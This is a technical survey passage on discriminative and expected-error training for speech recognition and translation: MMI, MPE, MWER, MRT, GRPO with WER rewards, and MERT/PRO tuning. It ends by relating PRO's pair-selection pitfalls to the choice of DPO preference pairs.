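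Subtraction helped less after MMI training. On the harder Librispeech test set, a transducer trained with cross-entropy had a WER of 4.9% with an external language model, and subtraction lowered this to 4.3%. After MMI, the WER was 4.3% with or without subtraction. On the harder development set, subtraction lowered the WER from 4.5% to 4.0% before MMI and from 4.0% to 3.8% after it. Yang and colleagues note that limited data and a short list of competitors keep real training from reaching the theoretical optimum.

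The change extended beyond the part of the network that resembles a language model. An estimate of the internal language model, extracted from that part, fit text equally well before and after MMI training. Replacing only the cross-entropy system's acoustic encoder with the MMI-trained one reduced WER from 4.9% to 4.4%. Replacing only the remaining components reduced it to 4.6%, and the complete MMI network reached 4.3%.

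A companion study by the same group, *Investigating the Effect of Language Models in Sequence Discriminative Training* (2023), indicates that subtraction does not explain all of MMI's benefit. All its recognisers subtracted an internal language model, and MMI still lowered WER from 4.6% to 4.3% with a language model over phones in the objective, and to 4.4% when every phone was equally probable.

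These results suggest that in preference tuning, the reference policy both slows the model's movement and, as a fixed term in the objective, determines which distribution the model moves toward. Replacing or removing it therefore changes the solution even if training is otherwise the same. The experiments measured this effect only in speech recognition, and the case for extending it to DPO is based on the algebra of the two optima.

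## Minimising expected error

Expected-error training adjusts the model to lower the average error of its outputs, weighted by their probability. Boosted MMI, by contrast, uses error counts only to decide how strongly to penalise each competing output. The methods below differ mainly in how they count errors and which outputs they include in the average.

### The objective and its gradient

Let $\gamma_i$ be the probability of output $i$ and $a_i$ its accuracy, for example one minus its WER. Minimising the expected error is the same as maximising the expected accuracy

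$$F = \sum_i \gamma_i\, a_i = \bar a$$

If the probabilities come from log scores $z_i$, as in MMI, the derivative of $\gamma_j$ with respect to $z_i$ is $\gamma_j(\mathbb{1}[i=j] - \gamma_i)$. Multiplying by $a_j$ and summing over $j$ gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i} = \gamma_i\,(a_i - \bar a)$$

Each output's gradient is its probability times the result of its accuracy minus the average accuracy. In the following example, the average accuracy is 0.63. The last column shows what the MMI gradients would be if B were the target transcript.

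| Output | Probability | Accuracy | Accuracy minus average | Expected-accuracy gradient | MMI gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.03 | −0.015 | −0.50 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.27 | +0.081 | +0.70 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.33 | −0.066 | −0.20 |

MMI pushes down hardest on A, the most probable competitor. Expected-error training barely moves A, because A's accuracy is close to average, and mainly pushes down C. This training also works when none of the candidates is perfect.

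The factor $\gamma_i$ weakens the signal from improbable outputs. Suppose there are only two outputs, one fully right and one fully wrong, and the right one has probability $p$. MMI raises the right output's score with strength $1-p$, and expected-error training raises it with strength $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$ these strengths are 0.5 and 0.25, but at $p = 0.01$ they are 0.99 and 0.0099. Expected-error training therefore nearly ignores utterances that the model gets badly wrong, so it needs a good starting point, usually a model already trained for likelihood. Povey and Woodland described the objective as putting more weight on data near the decision boundary, where small parameter changes can correct an error.

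### From expected error to GRPO

The gradient can also be written as an average over outputs sampled from the model:

$$\nabla_\theta F = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(a(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The constant $b$, called a baseline, does not change the result, because the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is zero. With $b = \bar a$, each output contributes its probability times its accuracy minus the average accuracy, $\bar a$, as in the table. Reinforcement learning calls this the policy gradient with a baseline, and the REINFORCE algorithm estimates it from samples.

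Shannon (2017), in *Optimizing expected word error rate via sampling for speech recognition*, stated explicitly that speech recognition becomes a simple reinforcement learning problem if an action consists of outputting a whole word sequence. Shannon estimated the gradient from $I$ samples by subtracting their average loss from each sample's loss and multiplying by $I/(I-1)$. This factor corrects for including each sample's own loss in the average. It is 2 for two samples and about 1.01 for a hundred, and with a fixed number of samples it only rescales the learning rate.

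GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. If ten samples in the example contained A five times, B three times and C twice, the group average would be 0.63 and the standard deviation 0.21. The advantages would be −0.14 for A, +1.29 for B and −1.57 for C. Multiplying each advantage by its output's share of the group gives the gradient in the table divided by 0.21, so the update for this input has the same direction.

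Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each input influences the update. If the accuracies were 0.96, 0.99 and 0.93, the differences between them and the expected-accuracy gradients would be a tenth as large, but the GRPO advantages would stay the same. An easy recording with small differences in accuracy between its transcripts can therefore influence a GRPO update as much as a hard recording with large ones.

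Implementations of GRPO that average the loss over an output's tokens divide by its length, so each token of a bad 200-token transcript is penalised a tenth as much as each token of an equally bad 20-token transcript. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes this division, along with GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO's clipping has an effect only if developers make several updates with the same samples, because the probability ratio is exactly 1 at the first update.

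### Phones, words and states in lattices

Povey and Woodland's MPE criterion applied expected-error training to lattices:

$$F_{\mathrm{MPE}}(\lambda) = \sum_{u=1}^{U} \frac{\sum_W p_\lambda(X_u \mid W)^{\kappa}\, P(W)\, a(W, W_u)}{\sum_W p_\lambda(X_u \mid W)^{\kappa}\, P(W)}$$

Here $a(W,W_u)$ is the number of correct phones (speech sounds) in transcript $W$ minus the number of inserted phones. Minimum word error (MWE) training has the same form but counts words.

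A lattice holds too many transcripts to score one at a time, so the gradient is computed for each arc, a single phone with a start and an end time. The gradient for arc $q$ is proportional to $\gamma_q(\bar a_q - \bar a)$, where $\gamma_q$ is the probability that a transcript passes through the arc, $\bar a_q$ is the average accuracy of transcripts that pass through it, and $\bar a$ is the average accuracy of all transcripts in the lattice. An arc shared by all transcripts has a gradient of zero, as in MMI. The MMI update then takes its reference statistics from arcs with positive gradients and its competitor statistics from arcs with negative ones.

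An exact error count would require aligning every transcript with the reference. Povey and Woodland instead scored each phone by its overlap in time with a reference phone. A phone that covers a fraction $e$ of the reference phone scores $-1+2e$ if the two match and $-1+e$ if they differ. With full overlap, a correct phone scores 1 and a substitution scores 0. Two copies of the correct phone that each cover half of the reference phone both score 0, which gives the same total as one correct phone (1) and one insertion ($-1$).

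On 265 hours of telephone speech, likelihood training gave a WER of 45.6%, MMI 41.8% and MPE 40.8%. The MPE system also used I-smoothing, which mixes likelihood statistics into the update. MMI with I-smoothing reached 41.4%, so the change of objective accounts for about 0.6 points of the 1.0-point difference between MMI and MPE.

MWE is closer to the test metric than MPE, but this did not help on new speech. In experiments with 68 hours of data, Povey and Woodland measured training error with the same weak language model they used in training. MWE lowered this error from 41.8% to 25.9%, and MPE lowered it to 27.9%. On test speech, MWE reached 43.3% and MPE 43.1%. Most of the gap on the training data came from different amounts of smoothing. With the smoothing setting used for MWE, MPE reached 26.2% on the training data and still 43.1% on the test speech. The test difference, measured on about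 three hours of speech, is too small to show that counting phones is better than counting words.

Neural acoustic models mostly used sMBR, which measures error as the number of wrongly labelled states. This number is a sum over frames, so it is easy to compute on a lattice. The number of word errors is not a sum over frames, so exact methods had to expand the lattice, and Shannon cites a practical limit of 10 to 20 words per utterance.

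Shannon avoided the expansion by sampling 100 paths from each lattice and counting the word errors in each path. This lowered WER on queries to Google Home speakers from 6.6% with sMBR to 6.2%. On voice search, the relative reductions were 3% to 6%, although sMBR might have done better there with a smaller learning rate.

These results favour the word-level count, unlike the 2002 results. The amount of data may explain the difference, since Shannon trained on 15 to 20 million utterances. Counting errors in smaller units gives more information per utterance, which is most useful when there are few utterances. Shannon noted that earlier comparisons also disagreed and did not study the question systematically.

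### Word errors in n-best lists

Networks that output text directly do not produce lattices in normal use. Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-based Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, used n-best lists from beam search, which extends only the most probable partial outputs at each step. Their minimum word error rate (MWER) loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{MWER}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat P(y_i \mid x)\,\big[E(y_i) - \bar E\big], \qquad \hat P(y_i \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)}$$

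where $E(y_i)$ is the number of word errors in output $i$ and $\bar E$ is the average over the list. Prabhavalkar and colleagues trained on about 12,500 hours of voice search, with four outputs per list and a small cross-entropy term to keep training stable. WER fell from 8.1% to 7.5% for a network that reads the audio in one direction, and from 7.2% to 6.9% for one that reads it in both. The first result matched a conventional recogniser trained with cross-entropy and sMBR. After rescoring with a large language model, the gain for the one-directional network was 8.2% in relative terms, the largest in the study.

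Prabhavalkar and colleagues also estimated the expected error from random samples. Training on this estimate halved the expected number of word errors on held-out data, but the transcripts chosen by beam search became worse. The objective averages over all outputs, while users see only one. In the earlier example, moving 0.1 of probability from C to A raises the average accuracy from 0.63 to 0.66, but the recogniser's answer does not change because A was already the most probable output. The researchers suspected a similar mismatch in their results, since sampling includes improbable outputs that beam search never considers.

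*Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) reports that minimum word error rate (MWER) training improves end-to-end networks less than it improves older systems that combine a neural acoustic model with an HMM. One possible reason is that the older systems had first been trained on individual frames, whereas end-to-end networks had already learned from whole transcripts.

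### Minimum risk training for translation

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought the objective to neural translation as MRT. For each source sentence, the model samples up to 100 translations. The method removes duplicates, adds the reference translation to form a set $S$, and minimises

$$\tilde R(\theta) = \sum_{y\in S} Q(y \mid x)\,\Delta(y), \qquad Q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

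The loss $\Delta(y)$ is usually the negative of a smoothed BLEU score for the sentence. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how sharply $Q$ favours probable translations, as $\kappa$ does in MMI. If the log-probabilities of two translations differ by 20, the odds between them are about 485 million to one with $\alpha = 1$ and 1.1 to 1 with $\alpha = 0.005$, the value Shen and colleagues chose. Their BLEU score fell sharply with $\alpha = 0.1$ and was also worse with $\alpha = 0.0001$.

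At $\alpha = 0.005$, all translations in the set have nearly equal weight, so the gradient for each is roughly proportional to its score minus the average score. This is algebraically close to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

The table gives BLEU scores on a scale of 0 to 100 for the same network before and after MRT.

| Test set | Likelihood training | MRT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
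| Chinese–English, 2002 | 35.13 | 40.36 | 5.23 |
| Chinese–English, 2003 | 33.73 | 40.93 | 7.20 |
| Chinese–English, 2004 | 34.58 | 41.37 | 6.79 |
| Chinese–English, 2005 | 31.76 | 38.81 | 7.05 |
| Chinese–English, 2008 | 23.57 | 29.23 | 5.66 |
| English–French, 2014 | 29.88 | 31.30 | 1.42 |
| English–German, 2014 | 16.45 | 18.02 | 1.57 |

Shen and colleagues suggested that the gains from Chinese were much larger because those datasets have four reference translations per sentence and because Chinese differs more from English than French or German does. Two people compared Chinese–English translations of 100 sentences without knowing which system had produced them. One preferred MRT in 54% of cases and likelihood training in 22%, and the other preferred MRT in 53% and likelihood training in 25%.

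As with MWE, the loss closest to the test metric was not always the best one. Translation edit rate (TER) measures the editing needed to turn a translation into the reference, so lower is better. On the Chinese–English validation set, training on sentence-level TER gave a TER of 53.83, and training on sentence-level BLEU gave 53.48. BLEU scores differed far more, at 30.14 after training on TER and 36.71 after training on BLEU. Shen and colleagues pointed to the difference between scoring single sentences in training and a whole corpus in testing.

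### Why renormalising over a sample changes the objective

*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) proved that MRT does not in general maximise the expected reward. This is because the division in $Q$ makes the probabilities of the sampled outputs sum to one. A sampled output can therefore gain probability only at the expense of others in the sample, whereas in the full objective it can also gain at the expense of outputs outside the sample.

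Sampling already selects outputs in proportion to their probability, and $Q$ then weights them by probability again. In the example with outputs A, B and C, suppose training draws two samples at a time and sets $\alpha = 1$. Weighting the samples equally gives average updates of −0.0075, +0.0405 and −0.0330 over all possible draws, exactly half the true gradients. Weighting them by $Q$ gives average updates of −0.0089, +0.0384 and −0.0295, which point in a different direction from the true gradient.

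The counterexample by Choshen and colleagues uses three outcomes whose probabilities all depend on one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5:

| Outcome | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | $\theta$ | 1 |
| b | $2\theta^2$ | 0 |
| c | $1 - \theta - 2\theta^2$ | 0.5 |

The expected reward, $0.5 + 0.5\theta - \theta^2$, is highest at $\theta = 0.25$. With two samples per step and $\alpha = 1$, however, the average MRT update is still positive at 0.25 and reaches zero only at about 0.295, so training settles there.

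The loss in this example is small, since the expected reward is 0.5605 at 0.295 and 0.5625 at the optimum. The proof shows that the method can miss the optimum, but not how much worse this makes a real translation system. The example depends on the shared parameter. If a model could set the probability of each output independently, the best output would gain from every comparison in which it appeared, and both objectives would eventually give it all the probability. Real networks share parameters across outputs, so the bias can affect the solution they converge to.

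MWER also renormalises probabilities over its n-best list and ignores the probability outside it. GRPO weights each sample equally, so the proof about renormalisation does not apply to it, but dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards also changes its objective. Choshen and colleagues also questioned the reported gains, because a constant reward improved BLEU almost as much as a real one.

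### GRPO in speech recognition

GRPO with a WER reward has brought expected-error training back in speech recognisers built on language models. The *Fun-ASR Technical Report* notes that this method is similar to MWER.

Shivakumar and colleagues at Amazon applied GRPO to speech recognisers with 2 and 8 billion parameters. On familiar types of speech, the largest relative reduction in WER was 18.4%, from 10.9% to 8.9%, for the larger model on German parliamentary speech. Average WER on parliamentary speech in five languages fell from 9.66% to 8.98%. On audiobooks, where WER was already low, the average rose from 4.87% to 4.95%.

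The effect was much larger on meeting recordings, which neither supervised training nor GRPO had included. With headset microphones, the WER of the larger model fell from 100.3% to 22.2%. Nearly all of the drop came from insertions, which fell from 82 to 4.6 per 100 reference words, while deletions rose slightly. Such insertions are typical of hallucination, where the model writes words that nobody spoke. In supervised training, the model always continues a correct transcript, so training does not include its own runaway outputs. GRPO samples those outputs and gives them a low reward.

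Shivakumar and colleagues compared three rewards on the smaller model: negative WER, the negative number of errors, and 1 for a perfect transcript with 0 otherwise. The exact-match reward did worse on difficult speech, where often no sample in a group is perfect and the group gives no signal. The other two should be equivalent under the published formula, because all outputs in a group share the same reference length and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Yet their audiobook averages were 5.49% and 5.64%, which suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance. Switching from GRPO to Dr. GRPO with the exact-match reward changed the averages by at most 0.06 points.

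Later systems supplemented the WER reward. Fun-ASR's developers added rewards for recognising keywords, a penalty proportional to the length of hallucinated text, and a reward of −1 for answering in the wrong language. With GRPO, average WER fell from 8.78% to 8.42% on complete recordings and from 10.05% to 9.13% in streaming use.

An ablation by Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, indicates why WER alone may not be enough. They trained with different rewards and data, then tested on recordings longer than 20 seconds:

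| Reward | Training data | WER (%) | Insertions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No GRPO | – | 6.35 | 2.72 |
| WER | Random | 6.63 | 3.05 |
| WER and hallucination | Random | 6.54 | 3.01 |
| WER and hallucination | Hard and long recordings | 6.25 | 2.69 |
| WER, hallucination and keywords | All, including keyword-rich speech | 6.03 | 0.86 |

A WER reward on random data increased both WER and insertions. The full combination cut insertions by two thirds, but it introduced the keyword reward and new data at the same time, so the table does not separate their effects. The totals also imply that substitutions rose from about 2.8% to 4.4%, so other errors offset most of the reduction in insertions.

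*NIM4-ASR* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2026) changes the accuracy reward to $e^{-2\,\mathrm{CER}}$, where CER is the character error rate. Reducing CER from 10% to zero adds 0.18 to this reward, while reducing it from 60% to 50% adds only 0.07. Unlike a linear reward cut off at zero, it distinguishes between outputs with error rates above 100%. A separate hallucination term is −1 if the output is more than twice or less than half as long as the reference.

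After this training, average error rates fell from 2.71% to 2.44% on public Mandarin tests and from 3.55% to 3.48% on English ones. Hallucinations in song lyrics fell from 0.215% to 0.081% of samples, but the rates for English and for mixed Mandarin and English did not change. Xie and colleagues say the gains from reinforcement learning are not yet stable enough.

*Diarization-Guided Qwen-ASR Adaptation for Multilingual Two-Speaker Conversational Speech* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with a reward that combined accuracy with penalties for hallucination, repetition and unusual length. Supervised training on the task's data had already lowered the average error rate from 30.53% to 24.3%, and training on synthetic speech had lowered it to 23.78%. GRPO reduced it only to 23.70%. Wu and colleagues saw its main benefit as more stable output on long, noisy segments.

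The system sampled only two transcripts per recording. With a group of two, the average lies halfway between the rewards and the standard deviation is half their difference. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1 whenever the rewards differ, whether by one word or by fifty, so the model learns which transcript is better but not by how much.

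## Learning from pairs of translations

Developers of statistical translation systems first tuned the weights of the systems' components by searching for the values that gave the best BLEU score. This search stopped working as the number of weights grew from a dozen to thousands, and many researchers instead trained the system on pairs of candidate translations of the same sentence, so that it learned to score the better one higher. Preference tuning does the same with a language model's answers. In both fields, researchers often use an automatic score to choose the training pairs, and translation researchers found that a bad rule for choosing them could ruin an otherwise sound method.

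### Minimum error rate training

Developers of a statistical system estimate its component scores from up to tens of millions of sentence pairs, then tune the weights of those scores on a separate development set. Neubig and Watanabe (2016), in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, put its usual size at about a thousand sentences. The set has to be separate because the phrase table contains long phrases copied from its training data, and tuning on the same sentences would make the system rely too heavily on those phrases.

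Och's minimum error rate training (MERT) tunes the weights directly for BLEU, although BLEU has no useful gradient. If all weights move along a straight line, $w + t\,d$, the score of each candidate is a linear function of the step size $t$. Suppose a sentence has three candidates with scores $1+2t$, $3$ and $2-t$. The system outputs the third when $t$ is below −1, the second when $t$ is between −1 and 1, and the first when $t$ is above 1. MERT collects these switching points for all sentences. No output changes between two neighbouring points, so BLEU is constant there, and MERT can find the exact best step along the line by computing BLEU once per interval. It then searches in another direction, often along a single weight.

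This search needs a finite set of candidates. The system translates the development set with its current weights and adds the n-best list for each sentence to the lists from earlier rounds. MERT tunes the weights on the combined lists, and the system translates again. Old candidates stay in the lists so that the search does not return to weights that have already produced bad translations.

Each line search is exact, but MERT as a whole finds only a local optimum and works poorly with many weights. Cherry and Foster, in *Batch Tuning Strategies for Statistical Machine Translation*, put the practical limit at about 30. Hopkins and May (2011), in *Tuning as Ranking*, tested the limit on artificial data with 500 "sentences", 100 "translations" of each, random component scores, and a known set of correct weights. MERT quickly became unable to recover the weights as their number rose from 10 towards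 1,000. On real systems with hundreds or thousands of weights, its BLEU scores stayed near zero.

### Variation between runs

Two MERT runs on the same data usually end with different weights, because the search starts from random points or moves in random directions. In *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011) tuned two Chinese–English systems 300 times each. The systems averaged 48.4 and 49.9 BLEU on the test set, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.4. If a researcher runs each system once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the observed gain could be 0.3 or 2.7 points.

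Significance tests did not protect against this. When Clark and colleagues compared a lucky run of the weaker system with an unlucky run of the better one, the p-value was 0.25. When they compared an unlucky run of the weaker system with a lucky run of the better one, it was 0.0003. For two German–English systems only 0.2 points apart, the p-value ranged from 0.003 to 0.95. They recommended at least three tuning runs per system, and more for small effects.

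Other researchers tried to make the search more reliable. Standard implementations already restarted it from about 20 random points. Cer, Jurafsky and Manning (2008), in *Regularization and Search for Minimum Error Rate Training*, gained 0.98 and 0.61 BLEU on two test sets with a random search strategy, and found a way to regularise the objective that also helped. Doubling all the weights leaves every output and the BLEU score unchanged, so, as Cherry and Foster point out, the usual penalty on large weights has little effect. Searching lattices instead of n-best lists also helped. On a Chinese–English system with 18 weights, it raised Cherry and Foster's MERT result from 31.58 to 32.39 BLEU and cut the standard deviation from 0.42 to 0.22.

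### MIRA and pairwise ranking

The margin infused relaxed algorithm (MIRA) handles thousands of weights by updating them after each sentence. It picks two translations with high model scores, a "hope" translation with high BLEU and a "fear" translation with low BLEU. It then makes the smallest change to the weights, up to a cap, that puts the hope translation's score ahead of the fear translation's by a margin equal to their difference in BLEU. Boosted MMI uses the same kind of margin but sums over all competitors instead of using just one. To compute BLEU for one sentence, MIRA adds the sentence's counts to those of recently translated sentences. In Cherry and Foster's comparison of eight tuning methods, a version of MIRA that searched lattices was the most consistent.

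Hopkins and May wanted something that developers could add to a MERT system in a few hours. Their pairwise ranking optimization (PRO) keeps MERT's outer loop and replaces the line search with a classifier:

1. Translate the development set and add the new n-best lists to those from earlier rounds.
2. For each sentence, draw 5,000 random pairs of candidates.
3. Discard pairs whose sentence-level BLEU scores differ by less than 0.05.
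4. Keep the 50 remaining pairs with the largest difference.
5. Train a linear classifier to tell which member of each pair is better, and use its weights in the next round.

Their example has two component scores, with weights −2 and 1. For the French "il ne va pas", the candidate "he goes not" has component scores (2, 4) and BLEU 0.28, while "she not go" has (6, 1) and BLEU 0.12. The classifier receives the difference (−4, 3) with the label "better". The current weights give this difference a score of 11, which is positive, so they already rank the pair correctly. For "je ne vais pas", the weights give "I go not" a score of 3 and "we do not go" a score of −7. This order is wrong, because "we do not go" has the higher BLEU, 0.18 against 0.15, but the filter discards the pair because the gap of 0.03 is too small.

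With a logistic classifier, the loss for a better translation $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$ is, up to a constant factor,

$$-\log \sigma\big(w\cdot h(x,y^+) - w\cdot h(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $w\cdot h$ is the weighted sum of component scores. This is the loss of a Bradley–Terry reward model whose reward is linear. Replacing $w\cdot h(x,y)$ with $\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y)$ turns it into the DPO loss. The correspondence follows from the algebra and covers only the loss. PRO adjusts a few thousand weights at most and has no reference policy.

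PRO recovered the correct weights almost perfectly in the artificial test, at every size up to 1,000. On real data, it matched the older methods. For Arabic–English, a phrase-based system reached 41.2 BLEU with MERT and 15 weights, 41.7 with MIRA and 6,333 weights, and 41.9 with PRO and the same 6,333.

The weak point was the choice of pairs. Hopkins and May favoured pairs with large gaps in quality because they wanted the system to prefer good translations to bad ones, "and not to tease apart small differences". They chose the sampler's settings (5,000, 0.05 and 50) by trial and error on one Urdu–English system. Cherry and Foster tried many variants of this sampler and found none that worked for all their language pairs. They also noted that PRO gets equal credit for every correctly ordered pair, even though some pairs affect the final BLEU score far more than others.

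### Why BLEU+1 favoured short translations

PRO needs a score for each sentence, and plain BLEU is zero for any sentence without a matching four-word sequence. PRO therefore uses BLEU+1, which adds one to the counts in each precision:

$$p_n = \frac{m_n + 1}{h_n + 1}$$

where $m_n$ is the number of matching $n$-word sequences and $h_n$ is the number in the candidate. Systems tuned this way produced translations that were too short. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, traced much of the problem to this smoothing.

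The added match implies an extra word in the reference, but the brevity penalty still uses the old reference length. With a ten-word reference, a ten-word candidate gets no penalty. If the reference length also grew by one, that candidate's score would be multiplied by $e^{1-11/10} = 0.90$, and a candidate would need at least eleven words to avoid the penalty. The smoothing also helps short candidates more when precision is equal. For example, it raises a precision of 2/4 to 0.60 but one of 5/10 only to 0.55.

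Scoring sentences separately adds to the bias. In corpus BLEU, a long translation of one sentence can make up for a short translation of another. A sentence-level score doesn't account for this, so tuning favors a slightly short translation of each sentence, and the shortfalls add up across the corpus.

Nakov and colleagues tested these explanations on three Arabic–English set-ups. The table gives output length divided by reference length on the tuning data.

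| Method | News, four references | Talks, one reference | Talks, tuning and test sets swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO with BLEU+1 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| PRO, smoothed brevity penalty | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.991 |
| PRO with corpus-level BLEU | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MIRA with BLEU+1 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.974 |
| MIRA with its usual BLEU | 1.006 | 1.002 | 0.998 |

MIRA also produced short output when it used BLEU+1, so most of the bias toward short output came from the objective. MIRA's output was still longer than PRO's under the same objective, which suggests that PRO's procedure also contributed. Smoothing the brevity penalty raised test BLEU by 0.20, 0.04 and 0.65 points. A cruder remedy, a bonus for translations longer than the reference, made the output too long on the talks. The length ratio rose to 1.024 and 1.033, and test BLEU fell by 0.71 and 0.05 points.

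### Overlong negative examples

Smoothing should distort scores less in longer sentences, so the same team tried tuning on the longer half of the sentences in their development set. PRO's test score dropped by three BLEU points. In *A Tale about PRO and Monsters*, Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2013) traced the drop to the rejected translations, which had become very long and nearly worthless. The table gives the average length in words and BLEU+1, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the pairs that PRO kept.

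| Round | Length of better translation | Length of worse translation | BLEU+1 of better | BLEU+1 of worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.2 | 44.6 | 52.5 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 46.4 | 70.5 | 52.8 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 46.4 | 261.0 | 52.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 46.4 | 250.0 | 52.0 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 47.9 | 229.0 | 52.2 | 2.8 |

In the first round, the better translations were slightly longer than the worse ones, so the classifier learned to favour length. It favoured length too strongly, and the next n-best lists contained translations that were far too long. Their BLEU+1 scores were so low that pairing one with a translation of normal length gave a very large gap in score, and PRO keeps the pairs with the largest gaps.

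A few overlong translations can dominate the training data. PRO keeps only 50 of 5,000 random pairs. If five candidates in a list of 1,000 are overlong, about 1% of random pairs contain exactly one of them, which is enough to fill all 50 places. The lists also accumulate across rounds. If one round adds 1,000 overlong translations and the pool later grows to 25,000 candidates, about 380 of every 5,000 random pairs still contain exactly one. PRO therefore could not recover by producing better translations later, and its weights jumped from round to round.

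When two translations differ greatly in length, the classifier learns from them to avoid absurd length, but almost nothing about word choice or word order. If they differ by 200 words, a weight of 0.05 per word already separates their scores by 10, and the logistic loss is almost zero.

On Arabic–English test data, PRO scored 44.57 BLEU, against 47.53 for MERT and 47.80 for MIRA. PRO trailed MERT by a similar margin on a Spanish–English system, scoring 27.12 against 29.63. To test whether BLEU+1 was again the cause, Nakov and colleagues swapped the objectives of PRO and MIRA. MIRA with BLEU+1 still reached 47.59, while PRO with MIRA's objective fell to 21.35 and still produced overlong negatives. The earlier correction for short output raised PRO only to 45.71. The fault therefore lay in how PRO chose pairs. The starting weights also mattered, since PRO reached 47.55 without overlong negatives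 when it started from weights tuned by MERT.

They then tried different ways of choosing pairs. The table shows some of these, with test scores averaged over three runs. The last column gives the score after tuning on the full development set, where PRO worked normally.

| Rule for choosing pairs | BLEU, long half | Standard deviation | Length of worse translation | BLEU, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
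| Original PRO | 44.70 | 0.27 | 229.0 | 47.80 |
| Lengths differ by at most 10 words | 47.99 | 0.03 | 48.5 | 47.80 |
| BLEU+1 differs by at most 20 points | 47.73 | 0.14 | 55.5 | 47.85 |
| No candidate over 2 standard deviations from mean BLEU+1 | 48.05 | 0.12 | 47.2 | 47.47 |
| No candidate over 3 standard deviations from mean BLEU+1 | 47.12 | 1.35 | 168.0 | 47.53 |
| 50 random pairs | 47.87 | 0.15 | 48.5 | 47.59 |

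The length cut-off removed the problem without hurting results on the full set, and Nakov and colleagues recommended it as the default. The looser outlier filter failed because overlong translations stop being outliers once there are enough of them. In a simplified case, a share $p$ of the candidates has one very low score and the rest have one normal score. The low scores then lie $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations below the mean, so a limit of three standard deviations catches them only if they make up less than 10% of the pool, and a limit of two catches them only below 20%.

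Random acceptance was the simplest remedy, but it lowered the score on the full set by 0.21 BLEU, a small drop that still exceeds the standard deviations of the two results, 0.05 and 0.11. The random version also removed the minimum gap of 5 points, though the team's 2012 experiments suggest that this filter hardly matters when PRO keeps only the largest gaps. The drop is consistent with Hopkins and May's original reasoning, since random pairs include many translations of nearly equal quality.

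Dreyer and Dong (2015), in *APRO*, avoided choosing among pairs by rearranging the loss so that a classifier could train on all pairs in a list of $k$ candidates in time proportional to $k \log k$ instead of $k^2$. After ten rounds their method had higher BLEU than PRO for five of six language pairs, and after convergence it was equal or better for all six. Emptying the accumulated lists after ten rounds to remove bad early translations sometimes improved the final result.

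### Choosing preference pairs by the largest reward gap

Developers who use DPO often build their pairs as PRO did. They sample several answers to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. *BEACON* (2025), for example, does this with 16 answers in its best-of-N baseline and skips prompts whose answers all receive the same score. *Ada-RS* (2026) accepts each pair with a probability based on its reward gap, a scheme that Hopkins and May had also used as an alternative sampler.

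Any such rule changes what the model learns. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that, in DPO, an estimate of the gradient of expected quality that is unbiased for randomly drawn pairs becomes biased when a rule picks them. Training then improves a different objective, which gives more weight to the pairs the rule tends to pick. The same reasoning applies to PRO, where the objective shifted towards avoiding absurd length.

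The closest modern counterpart to the PRO study is *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), in which Xiao, Ye and colleagues trained four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO. They first used best-versus-worst pairs and raised the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200. Results did not improve steadily with more samples, and for most models they eventually declined. The researchers then sorted 200 answers per prompt by reward and built pairs from seven positions: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They trained each model on each of the 21 resulting kinds of pair, producing 84 trained models.

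The best results usually came from pairing a preferred answer two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected answer two below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, such pairs gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.18% on an 805-question test, about 3 points higher than pairing the best answer with the worst. A difference of that size could arise by chance in one model, so the similar pattern across the models is better evidence. Pairs with small gaps did much worse, with a win rate of 34.63% when the rejected answer was one standard deviation above the mean.

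These results agree with the PRO findings that pairs make poor training data when their members are nearly equal in quality or when the rejected one is extremely bad. Best-versus-worst pairs also had the lowest training loss, as one would expect if the model can tell the two answers apart too easily. The preferred position for the rejected answer, two standard deviations, matches the outlier limit that worked for PRO.

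That exact value is less certain than the general pattern. In their final method, Xiao and colleagues used the best of all samples as the preferred answer and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the worst of 200 is about 2.7 below. With 400 samples, this method reached a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for best-versus-worst pairs. But a published DPO model had already reached 48.2% with five samples per prompt, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the damage caused by extreme rejected answers.

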